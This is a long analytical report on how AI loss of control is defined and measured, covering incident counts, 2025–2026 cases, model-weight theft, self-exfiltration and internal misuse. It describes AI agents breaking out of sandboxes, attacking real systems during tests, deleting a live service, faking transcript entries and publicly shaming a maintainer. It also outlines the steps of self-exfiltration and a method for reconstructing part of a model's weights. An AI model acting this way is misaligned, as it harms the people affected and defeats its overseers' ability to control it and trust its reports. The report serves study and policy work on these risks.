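The four extinction scenarios are strict loss of control and the other eight are bounded. Since none of the 12 scores below 62, Stix and colleagues infer that researchers use "loss of control" only for very large events. This evidence is weak because they chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that subject seldom develop detailed scenarios about small incidents such as a deleted database.

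The two cheapest scenarios are also close enough to the threshold that small changes in the assumptions could change their classification. Stix and colleagues chose $3 billion for the theft because the original story mentions only "billions of dollars". (A footnote in their report gives the cheapest scenario as $30 billion, which would score 71.) Their figure for the email assistant assumes that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rises by one percentage point. If it rose by only a fifth of a point, the scenario would be a deviation.

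### What the price leaves out

Each scenario's severity score equals its persistence score, so all 12 points lie on the diagonal of the chart and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them close enough for these 12 scenarios.

Even that is doubtful for the email assistant, since in the story it takes years for everyone to notice the problem. Other cases are clearer. The agent that pays for itself and does nothing else would be very persistent but hardly severe. An AI that directed an air strike at the wrong building could kill hundreds of people in a moment and then stop as soon as someone told it to. Neither case fits any of the three degrees, because the definitions pair mild harm with easy containment and great harm with difficult containment.

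Time would be a more direct measure of persistence. OpenAI's shutdown after the Hugging Face breach took about ten days, and anyone can compare that with the time taken in another incident without knowing what either one cost.

Money is a poor measure of deaths, too. At $50,000 a life, an accident that killed 20,000 people and did no other damage would cost $1 billion, so it would count as a deviation, the category for "some harm or inconvenience". Stix and colleagues surely do not intend this. They suggest that later research could measure severity by effects on people's health or wellbeing instead.

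At the top of the scale, extinction scores only about four points more than a pandemic that kills a third of humanity. Bounded loss of control ranges from $1.4 billion to nearly $550 trillion, an almost 400,000-fold difference. A government would respond very differently to a large theft than to a pandemic, and Stix and colleagues expect later work to divide this category further.

Stix and colleagues also leave out gradual disempowerment, in which people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, government and culture as AI takes over more of the work, even if no system breaks a rule. A well-known paper on it was among the 130 works, but they considered the outcome too uncertain for their method. Putting a price on the outcome might mislead anyway, because the economy could keep growing while people lost influence.

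Disempowerment does enter the results indirectly. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from works by Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith that are mainly about humanity permanently losing power. Both works mention extinction as one way this could happen, and Stix and colleagues quantified that outcome. They concede that extinction may be overrepresented in their sample because it is unusually easy to quantify.

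The most serious practical problem is that nobody can know the degree of an event until it is over. The damage depends on how the event ends, and an attack will look minor if someone stops it early. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", and acknowledge that it can be hard to say when control was lost and that an event can escalate from one degree to the next. Yet Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the report, recommends different legal obligations and responses for each degree. That could work for duties that begin after the event, such as holding a public inquiry, but not for a duty to act during an emergency, because nobody would yet know which duty applied.

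The same summary calls the three degrees "approximate rather than numerically sharp". They are better suited to discussing scenarios than to writing rules.

### Counting the incidents of 2025 and 2026

The largest public count of real incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience project that searches X for reports posted by AI users. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. They included both scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and related behaviour that might lead to it, so an incident could involve open disobedience, or concealment without disobedience.

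They reached the figure in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score out of nine. A score of five meant that there was clear evidence of misbehaviour and that an innocent explanation was less plausible, though the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor. 895 posts scored at least five.
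4. They merged posts about the same event and removed those about experiments, which left 698 incidents.

Most of the incidents, 516 of them, scored five, the lowest qualifying score. None scored nine, and one scored eight. In that incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing of the kind.

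To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts themselves. Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.70). This is encouraging, but the sample is small. The test also shows only that Claude reads posts much as experts do, and a well-forged screenshot could fool both.

The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so people talking more about the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not know how many agents were running, so they cannot tell whether agents were behaving worse or people were simply using many more of them.

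The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. That is about ten a day, the same rate as in February and March. Unless the method has changed, July looks more like a return to an earlier peak than a sharp new rise.

The Observatory's method is also likely to miss some of the most serious incidents, because it depends on users posting what they see and leaves out experiments and tests. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during a test, and the evidence was in company logs.

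The public has to rely on developers to disclose incidents like that. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search and reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

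This was partly a mistake by the people running the test, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

The tests also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of its public models, although the models had been through safety training. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23, about three months after the earliest incidents in April, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Public knowledge of such incidents therefore depends partly on when a developer decides to look for them.

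There may be far more cases than these. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may turn out to be trivial or harmless. Parekh adds that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July.

### Almost everything is a deviation

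No published account puts the cost of any of these incidents near $1.4 billion. Under the three-degree scheme, they are all deviations, including the Hugging Face breach. A December 2025 case described in *Signals in the Noise* is also a deviation. An Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours.

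Stix and colleagues expected this result. They wrote in 2025 that no AI event had yet reached the level of the scenarios they studied. The scale is useful for showing that none of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a category that contains both an unwanted online purchase and a break-in by about 700 agents is very little help in deciding which incidents to worry about.

The formula can rank events within the category. A $30 purchase scores 10, and an incident that costs $1 million to clean up scores 41. However, an agent that broke into a hospital's network without taking or changing anything could rank below one that ordered the wrong sofa. An event that costs nothing gets no score, because zero has no logarithm.

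Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes events of this kind. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had used, though no system outside them was compromised. The damage was negligible, but Anthropic took the findings seriously enough to build a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

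### Watching for warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes looking at behaviour before there is any damage to count. It borrows a method called indications and warning from intelligence agencies. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours would suggest that a threat is approaching, and these are the indicators. An indication is documented evidence that one of them has actually occurred. The institute lists seven indicators:

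- scheming;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators, including through coordination with other AI systems;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding errors;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system has learned a goal that worked in training but causes harm in new situations;
- drift, in which a system's good behaviour gradually wears away after release.

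An observer can apply most of these while an incident is under way, which is a big advantage over a scale based on cost. But the institute's warning levels, from 0 to 5, are less clear. Level 2 means isolated incidents in production, that is, in systems people are using, and level 3 means consistent patterns of such incidents across deployments. The institute reported in February 2026 that all seven indicators had already appeared in production as well as in research, so the world was at level 2 or higher from the start. The Observatory's count would suggest level 3.

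These levels describe how common a behaviour has become, but some signs of level 4, such as three indicators appearing together, describe a single case. This makes it hard to use one scale for both the general situation and a particular incident.

The line between level 3 and level 4 is also somewhat unclear. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the report's three authors, said that it depends on whether the situation can be reversed. The published description of level 4 does not mention reversibility, so the Hugging Face breach could fall under either level. OpenAI was able to shut the agents down, which points to level 3 under Verma's explanation, but the breach arguably showed most of the published signs of level 4.

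### A scale for near misses

Most of the incidents that should worry a regulator are near misses, in which the damage was much smaller than it could have been. Some systems already distinguish near misses from other incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels AI events as incidents if harm has occurred and as hazards if it plausibly could. But these are only labels, and they depend on what counts as one event. For example, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry for all of the Observatory's July cases.

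Anthropic came closer to a real scale when it assessed its own testing incidents. It considered them less serious because each involved a single instance of Claude that did not work with other agents or hide evidence, and that kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given. In some cases Claude tried to stop the task. The Hugging Face breach looks far worse by these standards, since hundreds of agents worked together, went beyond their assigned targets and in some cases faked entries in their transcripts. Both events are deviations under the three-degree scheme, but these criteria distinguish between them. The criteria would be more convincing if someone other than the developer applied them.

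Another approach comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale can rate an event that released no radiation, based on how many safety measures failed and how many were left. A similar scale for AI could count how many monitors, sandboxes, access limits and off switches failed and how many were left.

It would also need to account for whether anyone knew the remaining measures were needed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI's off switch worked throughout the Hugging Face breach, but for more than a week nobody at the company knew there was a reason to use it.

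## Theft, copying and release of model weights

When someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer can still shut down its own copy but not the thief's, because an off switch works only on computers the developer can reach. The developer has lost control over the weights, meaning the power to keep others from using them, even though the model has not disobeyed anyone.

Definitions based on behaviour mostly do not cover this loss. The Safety Report's wording excludes the theft, just as it excludes a hijacking, because somebody controls the copy. The EU wording probably excludes it too, since the thief can direct, modify and shut down the model. But the theft comes much closer than the Hugging Face breach to meeting the Safety Report's condition on recovery, because recovering every copy may well be impossible.

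### Eight kinds of compromise

People often say that weights have been "compromised" without saying how. The ways this can happen differ a lot in what the developer loses and whether it can recover.

| Kind | What happens | What the developer loses | Can it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Someone gets into the storage that holds the weights | Confidence that nobody has copied or changed them | Yes, if good logs rule out copying |
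| Unauthorised use | Someone runs the model on the developer's machines without permission | Its say over who uses the model | Yes, by closing the account, though the user keeps the answers |
| Unauthorised modification | Someone changes the weights | Assurance that this is the model it trained and tested | Yes, from a clean backup, once somebody notices |
| Copying | Someone makes an extra copy inside the permitted environment | Knowledge of where the weights are | Yes, by finding and deleting the copy |
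| Exfiltration | Someone moves a copy outside that environment | The power to exclude others | Rarely |
| Self-exfiltration | The AI system moves the copy out | The power to exclude others, and direction of the system | Rarely |
| Accidental leak | The developer or a partner exposes the file by mistake | The power to exclude others | Only if nobody has downloaded it |
| Deliberate publication | The developer lets anyone download the file | The power to exclude others, by choice | No |

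An incident can move down this list quickly. A break-in is only unauthorised access until the intruder copies something, and investigators may not be able to tell whether that happened. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. On that account, the group could query the model but did not have its weights, so the incident stayed near the top of the list as unauthorised use, and Anthropic could end it by cutting off the access.

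Extra copies of the weights inside a company give thieves more places to steal them from. According to *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres, weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops. A thief could steal the model from one of these laptops even if the company's main storage is well guarded.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A leak that the developer did not intend can still be a deliberate act by whoever posts the file.

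### Self-exfiltration

In self-exfiltration, a developer loses control over both a system's behaviour and its weights. The system would first need permission to read its own weights file, or a way to bypass the access controls. It would then have to move a very large file out of the network without being stopped, find enough chips elsewhere, and start the program on them. A developer can prevent self-exfiltration by blocking any one of these steps, but the attempt would still be an alarming failure of control over the system's behaviour.

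The word "escape" does not distinguish the loss of model weights from less permanent incidents. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported the July incidents in *AISN #78* under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". The agents in the Hugging Face breach got out of their sandbox in that their commands reached other people's computers. But the test runs producing those commands were still OpenAI's, so OpenAI could end the attack by ending the runs. If the agents had taken a working copy of their weights with them, ending the runs would not have been enough.

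Companies tend to treat theft and self-exfiltration as a single security problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 developers, and its category of "containment measures" consists of security controls against either one. Combining the two is partly justified, because a limit on outgoing data stops a human thief and an AI equally well. But an AI agent working inside the company already has a valid account and some knowledge of the internal systems, which an outside thief would still have to get. The paper found that the policies' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and mostly described research still to be done.

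Self-exfiltration means that an AI system itself moves its weights out, regardless of who wants them moved. If a hacker takes over an agent and orders it to upload its own weights, that counts as self-exfiltration, even though the model was obeying a person throughout. Investigators would need to find out whether someone gave such an order, because that person would then have the copy, and it would probably keep following orders.

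### Why a copy is hard to get back

Anyone who has one copy of a file can make more. A thief who returns a stolen hard drive may have kept a copy, and the developer has no way of checking. If police seized the thief's servers quickly enough, they might recover every copy, but nobody could prove that they had.

The developer may also start responding late. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. The month before the developer finds out in the copied-weights case is short by comparison.

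The developer also cannot monitor a stolen copy, because the thief's requests do not pass through the developer's service. When a customer misuses a model through that service, the developer can read the requests, block them and close the account.

The safeguards inside the model can also be removed quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which further training on as few as ten carefully chosen examples undid a model's safety training for less than $0.20. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough, and that techniques for making models resist such tampering were still inadequate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. The developer would not know how many people had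 copies, and most of those people would have had no part in the theft.

### What still limits a thief

Running a stolen model requires chips. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Running costs have fallen since. Gomes cites figures showing that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 dropped more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

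Running costs therefore do little to stop a thief who wants one copy to help plan an attack. They matter much more to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers or run 100,000 agents at once, which takes a data centre. U.S. export controls on advanced chips are meant to make operating at that scale harder for Chinese companies, though smugglers get around them. Gomes mentions one network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year.

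A thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. This is a weak barrier, because the architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights.

Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the know-how to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report, points out that weights are a single digital object, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief who gets only the weights has the best model of the day but may fall behind again within a year.

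An open-weight model may match a stolen model's abilities within six months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release in April 2026. By the end of September, it was warning that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had comparable hacking skills and weak safeguards (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in that warning because it competes with Zhipu. But if the warning is right, anyone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have gained a lead of less than six months over people who waited to download a comparable model for free.

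*AI Security Priorities* is more pessimistic, warning that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. Both views could be right, depending on the thief. A criminal gang gets a tool that slowly goes out of date, while a rival developer can keep training the stolen model and use it to help build a successor. Even an outdated model is only worse relative to newer ones. If it could help someone hack into a hospital in April, it can still do so in October, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

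### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They divided attackers into five classes by resources and skill. With the experts, they estimated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each method.

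Each security level consists of the defences a developer needs to withstand one class of attacker. A defence against a particular method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use that method. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor login |
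| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

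The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the large size of the weight file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy that in about four and a half hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. If the only connection out of the storage were limited to one megabit per second, copying it would take about six months, which would give the security team a fair chance of noticing. The model could still answer many questions at that speed, because text needs little bandwidth. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would not work and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

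They disagreed even more about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), cites the U.S. government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

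In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo says that SL5's harshest restrictions would apply only to small groups within an AI company, because most of the company's work does not require direct access to the full weights.

RAND describes its levels as benchmarks, not a compliance regime. They set out what a developer would need to stop a certain class of attacker, but do not specify which attackers it should stop.

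### Where the leading developers stand

Defences at security level 3 (SL3) may keep out criminals but not a determined government. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3. Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly that level. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it.

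*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the matter, and that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint, since outsiders can't see much of what separates one level from the next. But Anthropic had conceded the main point in its own risk report in August, which described sophisticated insiders and state hackers with previously unknown attack methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

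It is unclear how much has changed since 2024. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Belfield could have said the same two years earlier. The companies may have moved from well below SL-3 to just below it, but developers do not publish their security levels, so outsiders cannot measure any progress.

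The remaining steps would be expensive. According to Mehta's summary of Rosen's advice in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, and a company that adopted them alone would risk falling behind. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

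### A stolen file that stays encrypted

Suppose the thief in the copied-weights case took an encrypted file and failed to get the key. This is exfiltration, because a copy has left the permitted environment. But the thief cannot run the model, alter it usefully or publish a working version.

If a thief takes encrypted weights without the key, the developer can encrypt its own weights under a new key and destroy every trace of the old one. Nobody, including the developer, can then open the stolen file. This is an exception to the rule that a developer can do nothing about a copy it cannot reach.

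The exception applies only if the thief never had the key, and encrypting stored weights does not guarantee that. Ordinary chips can only calculate with unencrypted weights, so an intruder on the running servers may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing, which RAND includes at SL4, addresses this by making the weights readable only inside a protected part of the hardware. In 2024, RAND's experts agreed that it was a promising next step but not yet ready for everyday use.

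Encryption also has to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026 the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. The discoveries are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affect the kind of encryption that protects stored files. A long delay still helps the developer, because a thief who needs ten years to decrypt the weights will get an obsolete model.

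A developer in this position has lost control of a file but has not yet lost control of a model. It would be sensible to count the theft as a near miss and keep monitoring it.

### A cloud company that holds the weights lawfully

Many developers run their models on computers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This is not exfiltration, because the weights are where the developer wants them, but the cloud company owns the machines, employs the guards and has physical access to the servers.

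In its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises to protect certain models from corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued in November 2025 that this has to include espionage teams at the cloud companies that host the weights, and that Anthropic probably could not stop them. Anthropic's side replied that it applies the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else. The dispute was partly over whether a cloud company's employees count as "insiders", since the policy excludes the most sophisticated insiders from its scope. The critic thought a definition that included practically everyone at Google or Amazon was too broad.

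Control is hard to define when a host may be able to take the weights but never does. If control means that nobody else could use the model, a developer that rents its computers may never have had it. If control means that nobody else uses the model without permission, the developer has it until the host breaks the contract, and may not find out when that happens. The second definition is closer to how people talk about a bank that holds their money. But it makes the developer's control depend on the host's good conduct, which is much easier to rely on when the host's machines cannot read the weights.

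### Rebuilding a model from its answers

In model extraction, an attacker works out a model's weights from its replies, without access to the weight file. This is possible in part. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have recovered entire chunks of an OpenAI model by sending queries to its public interface.

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of a language model's weights from its outputs. In its last step, a model typically multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* to get a score for each of the *V* fragments of text that could come next. *V* may be 100,000 while *h* is only a few thousand, so every list of *V* scores is a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. Someone who collects more than *h* complete lists can count the independent directions among them, which normally gives *h*, and then reconstruct *W* up to a change of coordinates. This does not directly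 reveal the earlier layers, where most of the weights usually are. The attack is much harder if the interface returns only text, without scores.

The stolen numbers correspond to the developer's own but are useless for running the model. A definition based on whether somebody else can operate the model would not count this theft, but an attacker who kept finding further layers would eventually be able to operate it. Nevo points out that decades of trial and error have shown that someone can use a cryptographic key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody can say the same of a model's weights.

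Distillation is different, and far more common. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model learns to behave like the strong one, but only in the areas the questions covered. It has its own weights, which may not even be the same in number, so AI Frontiers is misleading when it describes distillation as partly reconstructing the strong model's weights.

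In September 2026, three U.S. agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That month, Anthropic also accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

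Developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The accusations concern distilling somebody else's model without permission.

Distillation may be getting cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw that the security firm Xint found in the way OpenAI's systems condense long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Reasoning is valuable for distillation because it shows how a model reaches an answer.

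RAND lists both extraction and distillation among its 38 methods because it covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft. Grouping them is practical for a security team, since the same query limits help against both. It works less well as a definition of losing control over weights, because after distillation nobody else has the developer's model and the developer can still decide who runs it. The developer has lost only an advantage over a competitor. If that counted as loss of control, a company would also lose control of its weights whenever a rival caught up by reading its published research.

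### Is publication a loss of control?

A developer that openly releases a model's weights gives up control of them deliberately, but it ends up in much the same position as a developer whose weights are stolen. Neither can find all the copies, monitor them or recall them. A licence can forbid certain uses of released weights, but the developer will seldom know who is breaking it.

It would still be odd to say that Zhipu lost control of GLM-5.3, because the company wanted people to have the model and they now do. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so by their definition publication is an exercise of control. "Surrender" is a better word, because the developer chose to give up control and cannot take it back. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month after release can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the old one.

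Whether publishing a model's weights counts as loss of control depends on whose control is meant. The public and the government did not choose to release the model, and a dangerous copy poses the same practical problem for them whether it was published or stolen. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises the same worries about published models that security experts raise about stolen ones. A government should therefore include open-weight models when counting powerful models that can no longer be recalled, but leave them out when identifying companies that failed to protect their models. RAND leaves them out, reasoning that guarding a particular copy is pointless once anyone can download the file, but says developers should weigh the risks before publishing.

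### The argument that restricting weights makes people less safe

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts that published weights let people remove safeguards but argues that restriction may only move the danger elsewhere. Most countries cannot train advanced models. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those have the chips needed for AI. People in other countries must often choose between running an open-weight model on local machines and using a foreign company's service. If open models disappear, people may turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies or unregulated providers, and governments will know even less about what they are doing.

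Some of the evidence for this is indirect. Chip smuggling shows that people evade controls on chips, but not what they would do without open weights. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. That is a good example of people ignoring a ban, but a public chatbot runs on its provider's computers, where the provider can monitor it and shut it off.

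Gomes also argues that closed models have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI had never released, through a service that let customers train the model further. This shows that keeping the weights secret is not enough. But OpenAI could inspect the training examples, refuse the job or withdraw the service, while the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these.

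The breach at Hugging Face provides a stronger argument for releasing weights, because it involved people defending themselves. When commercial providers' filters blocked the company's staff from analysing the attack, they used an open-weight model instead. Without one, they would have had to persuade a provider to make an exception during the emergency. But attackers can download the same model. Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the model and on how quickly people can fix the weaknesses it finds.

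Gomes does not recommend unrestricted release. Gomes expects a ban to keep more users where somebody can check on them if it is combined with supervised, subsidised access to models in the cloud than if it is imposed alone, but would prefer to let weights circulate and put the controls in the chips, which could record or limit what they run. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use are an obstacle. Until enough of them are replaced, anyone with a copy of the weights could run it on older hardware without those controls.

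## Misuse by people with authorised access

Even if a developer's weights are secure and its model follows instructions, an employee can still use the model for a forbidden purpose. In the insider case, an employee uses an internal model to search for weaknesses in a former employer's network.

### Access and purpose

Internal misuse occurs when someone with authorised access to a model uses it for an unauthorised purpose. Many workplaces have the same problem. For example, a nurse is allowed to read patients' records to treat them, but the same login also lets the nurse look up a neighbour out of curiosity, which is not allowed.

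*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "privileged access", which means being able and allowed to use a model before its public release, and "privileged application", which is what people then do with it. A company might give access to all its staff, to a few teams or only to its chief executive. Applications range from answering everyday questions to replacing whole teams of workers. A list of who has access does not show which applications each person is allowed.

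A definition that depends on "unauthorised access" misses the insider case because the company did authorise the employee's access. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court ruled that he had not broken the federal computer-crime law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason for the search. The former employer in the insider case might have a complaint about unauthorised access to its own network, but that network is a separate system from the model.

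Definitions that depend on disobedience do not cover the case, because the model is following instructions and the company can halt it at any time. The Safety Report's definition clearly excludes it, and the EU wording probably does too. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might cover it, since searching a stranger's network probably goes beyond the system's intended scope. But the bill is mostly about systems that depart from what their designers or operators want, and a lawyer could argue that the employee was the operator and wanted the search.

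Purpose is also harder to check than access. A developer's security researchers may have good reason to ask a model to look for weaknesses in a network whose owner has agreed to the test. Their logged sessions could look almost identical to the employee's. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring everything that model does in internal use, including its written reasoning. Such monitoring would record the employee's sessions, but it would find nothing wrong with them if it checked only whether the model was disobeying instructions. Someone also has to check whether the instructions themselves are for forbidden work.

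Taken literally, the definition of internal misuse covers some trivial cases. For example, an employee may not have permission to use an internal model to plan a holiday. A company can exclude such cases by allowing minor personal use, but a regulator would need a threshold based on severity.

### Four kinds of internal misuse

Cases of internal misuse differ in whose rules the person breaks and in who is in a position to stop it.

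| Who misuses the model | Whose rules does the use break? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee acting alone | The company's | Managers and security staff, once they know |
| A contractor or infiltrator | The company's | The same people, though an outside backer may help to hide it |
| A leader of the company | The company's | The board, or staff who refuse to help |
| The company itself | None of its own, though perhaps the law's | Courts, regulators and legislators, if they find out |

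An employee acting alone is in principle the easiest case to deal with, because everyone else at the company wants the misuse to stop. An infiltrator takes the job to serve someone else, such as a foreign government. The infiltrator's login is valid, although the company would never have issued it had it known this. It makes sense to count this as internal misuse, because the login software will treat the infiltrator like any other employee.

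The reported Mythos Preview incident is different because the outsiders who used a contractor's access never had permission of their own. If the contractor had run the same queries for a private purpose, that would have been internal misuse.

### Leaders and hidden loyalties

An executive who misuses a model may also be the one who decides what counts as misuse. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and eventually use it to gain power for themselves. They might plan this from the start or drift into it. Ordinary corporate abuse usually requires other people to carry out orders, and they can object or keep copies of emails. An AI system could do much of the work without exposing the executive to either risk.

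*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to governments. People who want to seize a country have traditionally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat them. If AI systems do those jobs, a small group may need hardly anyone else's help. The paper discusses AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and powerful AI abilities that only a few people can use.

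A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve everyone but favours one person or group when it matters. The simplest way to create something like this is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could write anything there could tell the model always to act in the employee's own interest. They mention a somewhat related case from early 2025, when the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This would be internal misuse if an employee added the line without permission. If the company approved it, it was acting within its own rules, though perhaps against its users' interests.

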